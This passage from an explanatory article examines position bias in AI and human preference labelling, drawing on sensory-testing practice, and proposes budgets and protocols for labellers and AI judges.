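Lee and colleagues kept all the pairs. They took the probability that the labeller gave to each summary, averaged it over the two orders, and trained the reward model on the averages, such as 60% to 40%. Averaging the probabilities keeps contradictory pairs as weak preferences but causes the shrinkage described above. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the full 0.45 in the worked example without extra labelling, if the labeller's probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry formula with a constant order term.

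People preferred summaries from the model trained with PaLM 2 L's labels to those from its starting point 71% of the time. The figure was 73% with human labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. It was still 68% with labels from PaLM 2 XS, which had chosen the same slot in both orders on more than half of the pairs. This is consistent with averaging turning position bias into noise, which a large dataset can partly overcome. The evidence is indirect because nobody trained a model on PaLM 2 XS's labels without the averaging.

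Lee and colleagues also had PaLM 2 XS score summaries one at a time from 1 to 10 during training, so no summary came first or second. People preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained on the same labeller's pairwise labels. The researchers attribute this to using the scores directly as the reward, which avoids a separate reward model that goes out of date. The absence of position bias may also have helped, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

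Later projects more often delete contradictory verdicts. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) collects AI preferences between music clips and keeps a label only if the verdict stays the same when the clips are swapped. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (November 2026), a judge compared 382 pairs of answers twice and gave the same verdict both times on 307. The researchers used most of these to train a small model directly, without a reward model. After an early round of training on 89 pairs, the model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons, lost two and tied four. They did not train a second model on the unfiltered pairs, so the filter's effect is unknown.

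Developers often discard close pairs even without a swap test. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar answers before training, and Qwen2's developers kept only the answers that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. The paper calls this wasteful and adapts the training formula to use ties.

### How much could the order of the labels matter?

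The closest experiments varied something other than presentation. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers on labels that the same model produced with different prompts. The labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time with one prompt and 78.0% with the other. People preferred the summariser trained on the slightly better labels 59% of the time, or about 55% after adjusting for length. Position bias can easily lower label accuracy by two points, so it could plausibly have a visible effect on the final model. But this experiment compared only one pair of models, and the prompts may have changed more than the labels' accuracy.

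The same experiment suggests that a developer could miss such an effect by testing only the reward model. The reward model behind the worse summariser agreed with people 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one behind the better summariser.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from training that allows for bias in AI labels than from training that ignores it. It counts any systematic difference from human labels as bias, and in some of its tests the AI model Qwen3-1.7B both stood in for the human labellers and judged the outcome. The size of the harm from order alone therefore remains a prediction of the Bradley–Terry model with a constant order term, although some judges' order bias changes from task to task.

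## Which sensory practices transfer to AI labelling, and what do they cost?

Most of a sensory laboratory's working rules are useful for human labellers, who get tired and remember earlier items. AI judges need fewer of them, because a fresh call for each comparison replaces rinsing, waiting and rest breaks. The rule to use many assessors transfers worst to AI judges, because a thousand calls to one model still come from a single judge, and different models often make the same mistakes.

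Tasting and labelling also differ within a single comparison. Labellers can reread both answers, but reading takes much longer than taking a sip. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people rated 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. An AI judge receives both answers in one prompt, so even in a fresh call one answer can affect its assessment of the other.

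### Warm-up samples

People try a warm-up sample before the test begins, and its score doesn't count. Compusense's *Design Good Tests* recommends one at the start of each set, because the first sample is the only one that doesn't follow another. Mitchell's extra whiskey served as a warm-up and removed the order bias from the pair after it.

In *Multi-Sip Time–Intensity Evaluation of Retronasal Aroma after Swallowing Oolong Tea Beverage*, 25 people drank the same tea ten times and tracked the strength of its aroma for a minute after each swallow. The aroma peaked later and more weakly on the first trial than on the others. The participants had not practised, so some of the change may come from learning the task. Angulo, Lee and O'Mahony (2007), in *Sensory difference tests*, found that a warm-up helped a less sensitive group of tasters tell samples apart.

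The equivalent for labellers is an unscored practice pair at the start of each session, which takes a few minutes. The evidence that this helps is indirect, and the practice pair could itself bias later labels, since the first label in Microsoft's data influenced about ten later ones. Giving labellers different practice pairs would stop this bias from pushing everyone in the same direction.

An AI judge that gets each pair in a fresh call needs no warm-up, because every pair is the first in its call. When the judge gets a batch of pairs in one call, an unscored warm-up item at the start could absorb a first-item effect as large as the one Li and Ding found in Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge's verdict on that item could still influence the next one.

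### Rinsing and waiting

Wine from grapes exposed to wildfire smoke leaves an ashy aftertaste, which makes it a hard test for rinsing. *Evaluation of Different Interstimulus Rinse Protocols on Smoke Attribute Perception* (Fryer, Collins and Tomasino, 2021) compared water, a pectin solution and mouthwash, and had tasters rate the lingering flavour every 30 seconds. Waiting mattered more than the choice of rinse. After two minutes with pectin, the aftertaste of the smokiest wine was no longer distinguishable from that of the least smoky one, though with water it still was. Mouthwash also worked, but it changed how the wines tasted.

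Tasters rinse to remove an aftertaste, but labellers carry over a recent verdict or a standard of comparison, which a two-minute pause may not remove. Showing each labeller the pairs in a different random order at least prevents the same carryover from affecting every label on a pair. The equivalent for an AI judge is a fresh call for each pair.

### Session limits

In *Enhancing the Nutritional Value and Sensory Quality of Traditional Saudi Kleija*, a recent test of a wheat-flour pastry, each person tasted seven samples, with two minutes between samples and a five-minute rest after the fourth. The researchers describe seven as the usual maximum. In *Laboratory methods for sensory analysis of food*, Poste, Mackie and colleagues (1991) advise setting the limit in a trial run with the panel instead of giving a single number, because the limit depends on the product, the number of questions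 and the panel's motivation.

The labelling project *BanglaMemeX* (2026) capped work at 40 to 50 memes a day because its labellers reported losing attention after that many. They worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. The project did not compare them with a group that worked without limits.

Fatigue can also show up in the labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts over several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last batches. The rise was clear for two of the three labellers, and agreement between labellers fell most steeply in the same batches. The longer runs could also mean that the texts had become more alike.

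Paired comparisons allow a cleaner check. If the software randomly places answers on the left and right, the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, so runs of consecutive "left" or "right" choices should average two labels. A much higher average suggests that the labeller has stopped reading.

Breaks add many hours when reading is slow. At 5.2 minutes each, 10,000 verdicts take about 870 hours, and breaks on the *BanglaMemeX* schedule would add another 170 to 290 hours, or 20% to 33%. A single verdict should take less time than ratings on six qualities, but the breaks would add the same percentage. AI judges do not tire between calls, so they only need a limit on the number of items in a prompt.

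### Separate booths

Tasters sit in separate booths because a remark or a grimace from one can influence another. Developers can do the same for labellers at almost no cost by hiding other people's votes and any AI verdict until each labeller has answered.

Separate calls likewise prevent AI judges from reading one another's verdicts, but they don't make the judges independent. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

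$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth no more than 2.6. Rewording the prompt or raising the randomness setting made almost no difference. When all nine models agreed, they still contradicted the majority of 100 human labellers on 9% of questions.

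Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of material, so people also share errors, but less than the models do. The comparison slightly favours people, because the correct answers came from the same pool of labellers.

The best models can be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right answer on 91% to 93% of pairs from a benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than the three models' majority vote (91.5% compared with 93.3%). This effective panel size affects how wide the error bars should be, but it is a poor guide to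 accuracy.

### Screening

Some people cannot detect the differences a test is meant to measure. Fryer and colleagues had to exclude six tasters who never rated any wine as smoky. To avoid choosing such people, Poste and colleagues recommend testing two to three times as many candidates as the panel needs, using the kind of product it will judge. They advise against selecting people by their sensitivity to basic tastes, which may not predict how well they notice differences in food. The International Olive Council (2024) does measure candidates' sensitivity, but to attributes found in olive oil.

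This kind of screening is meant for panels that measure a product. A preference test needs people who resemble the customers, including those who are insensitive to differences. A developer who wants correct judgments of code should screen labellers for skill. A developer who wants to know what users like should exclude only people who ignore the answers.

Careless votes can distort a ranking. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10% of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, two of the three models they followed moved five places. Pairs with an obvious winner are a safer check for carelessness than low agreement, because careful annotators can also disagree. Four committed students with clear guidelines agreed little more than chance would predict when they judged answers to open-ended questions.

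Choosing 50 human labellers from 125 candidates, with 20 test pairs each, takes 2,500 verdicts, a quarter of a 10,000-verdict budget. Screening an AI judge takes only model calls. Poste and colleagues advise selecting a new panel for each product. This applies to AI judges too, because GPT-4o-mini's flip rate ranged from 13% to 50% depending on the pairs.

### Repeats are not extra people

Sensory researchers hide repeated samples in a test to check whether each person is consistent. Developers can hide repeated pairs in a labeller's work in the same way, preferably in a later session, when the labeller is less likely to remember them. Counting the repeats as if they came from new people is a mistake.

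Suppose that people differ in how often they choose system A over system B, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Sensory statisticians express this spread as $\gamma$, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same rate to 1 when each person always gives the same answer. Here it is about 0.1. If each person gives $k$ verdicts, the variance of the overall result is larger than the usual formula assumes by a factor of

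$$1+(k-1)\gamma$$

If ten people give 100 verdicts each, their 1,000 verdicts give as much information as about 92 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of 10.9. If 100 people give ten each, the 1,000 verdicts give as much information as about 530 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of 1.9.

In *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, Ennis and Bi simulated tests in which people differed, and the ordinary analysis gave false positives 44% of the time instead of 5%. Sometimes pooling is harmless. In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, 65 people took the same triangle test six times, and their individual scores varied about as much as chance alone would predict. Researchers have to check for extra variation, because no way of dividing tests among people is always safe. In *The beta-binomial*, Cubero Castillo, Ramírez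 Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018) spread about 200 tests over 28 to 100 people. Using more people tended to increase the extra variation when the products were similar and reduce it when they were clearly different.

Repeated calls to an AI judge can add very little information. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same material with randomness set to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, so a second call on the same pair adds almost nothing. The least stable judge changed up to 9.7%. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but finds that neighbouring models on a leaderboard are hard to separate mainly because of the limited number of prompts rather than the judge's noise. Five runs on a sample of the pairs would measure the judge's stability, and the remaining calls would be more useful on new prompts.

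Pooling several judges' votes causes the same error. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each, vote on sets of 100 pairs. Treating each set's 1,000 votes as independent produced a significant difference in 79% of sets drawn from one part of the benchmark, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

Even correct error bars show only how much the result might change if the same judges saw more prompts. To learn how often people would prefer each system, a developer still needs verdicts from a sample of people.

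### How to spend 10,000 verdicts

A developer collecting 10,000 verdicts can have 10,000 pairs judged once or 5,000 pairs judged in both orders. Both judges in the worked example pick X in 75% of verdicts when it is shown first and 45% when it is shown second. The stable judge always gives the same verdict on a pair shown in the same order, while the noisy judge decides every pair at random with those probabilities. The table below shows the standard error, in percentage points, of each design's estimate of the balanced win rate of 60%.

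| Design | Stable judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs, a coin toss decides each order | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 pairs, exactly half in each order | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 pairs, both orders | 0.57 | 0.47 |

With the stable judge, a second verdict on the same pair partly repeats the first, so a verdict on a new pair adds more information. Judging each pair in both orders would need about 50% more verdicts to match the precision of the 10,000 pairs split exactly in half between the two orders. With the noisy judge, the two designs are equally precise.

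Using both orders is better when pairs are scarce. If the developer has only 5,000 pairs, judging them again in the opposite order lowers the stable judge's standard error from 0.66 to 0.57. Using both orders is also better when the judge favours different slots on different pairs, because the swap cancels the bias within each pair. It is also better when individual verdicts matter, because position would decide about 3,000 of 10,000 single-order labels from the stable judge, and the data would not show which ones.

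Some research on human ratings favours collecting more responses on fewer items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two AI models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also recommends more responses per item, together with measures that account for the spread of responses. This advice suits a developer who wants to know how much people disagree about each item, but new pairs are usually a better use of the budget when estimating an average win rate.

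Judging a small sample of pairs in both orders provides most of the information missing from the single-order design. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 500 such pairs from the noisy judge would give an order term of 0.65 ± 0.15, meaning that the first of two equally good answers wins between 62% and 69% of the time. The same pairs would give the flip rate to within about four percentage points.

If the main data use random answer orders, they already show the judge's average lean toward one position, and the swapped sample shows how many verdicts change with the order (the flip rate). If one model's answers always came first, only the swapped sample can measure the lean, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out. Both measures are worth reporting, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports them for eight AI judges. Only GPT-5.4 had no clear lean in either of the benchmark's two conditions.

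A sensible way to use the 10,000 verdicts is therefore to judge 9,000 pairs once, half in each order, then judge 500 of them twice more, once with the answers swapped and once in the original order. The repeats in the original order measure ordinary inconsistency. The standard error is 0.49, only slightly higher than the 0.47 from judging 10,000 different pairs.

### A protocol for labellers

The steps below suit projects that measure which answers users prefer. "Labelling data" here includes judgments of search results and other text, because there are few experiments on labellers who compare AI answers.

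| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Recruit many people who resemble the users, and cap the number of verdicts from each | Sensory data and statistics |
| Exclude people who repeatedly fail pairs with an obvious winner | Labelling data on the harm from random votes; analogy for the test itself |
| Use a neutral question, the same layout for everyone and no model names | Labelling data for layout; analogy for the rest |
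| Start each session with an unscored pair | Analogy |
| Put each model's answers on each side equally often, and record the side, the labeller and the time | Labelling data |
| Work in blocks of up to 50 minutes with breaks, and set the daily cap in a trial run | Labelling practice without a controlled test |
| Hide other people's votes and AI verdicts | Analogy |
| In a later session, show each labeller 5% of their pairs swapped and another 5% unchanged | Labelling data for the swap; analogy for the delay |
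| Fit an order term, and calculate error bars that allow for differences between people and between prompts | Labelling data and statistics |

### A protocol for AI judges

Experiments on AI judges directly support most of these steps. Rotating judges is the cheapest improvement for a panel. *CyclicJudge* (2026) assigned judges to questions in rotation instead of at random, which cut the variance of MT-Bench scores by about 27% to 40% with the same five calls per question.

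| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Test candidate judges on close pairs from the actual task, in both orders, and again after any change of model version | AI data |
| Judge each pair in a fresh call, without model names or claims about other people's preferences | AI data |
| Show each model's answers first in half the pairs, and record the order | AI data |
| If the judge uses a rubric, average over about three random orders of its options; Xu and colleagues found random orders about as good as exactly balanced ones | AI data |
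| Judge about 500 pairs again with the answers swapped, and again unchanged | AI data for the method; the number comes from the budget example |
| Include some identical pairs to look for a lean towards one slot | Analogy |
| Keep contradictory verdicts and fit an order term for each judge | AI data |
| With several judges, rotate them over the pairs, and treat each pair as one observation if more than one judge votes on it | AI data |
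| Have people judge a random sample of the pairs before drawing conclusions about human preference | AI data on shared errors; the usual size of a consumer panel, over 100 people, comes from sensory practice |
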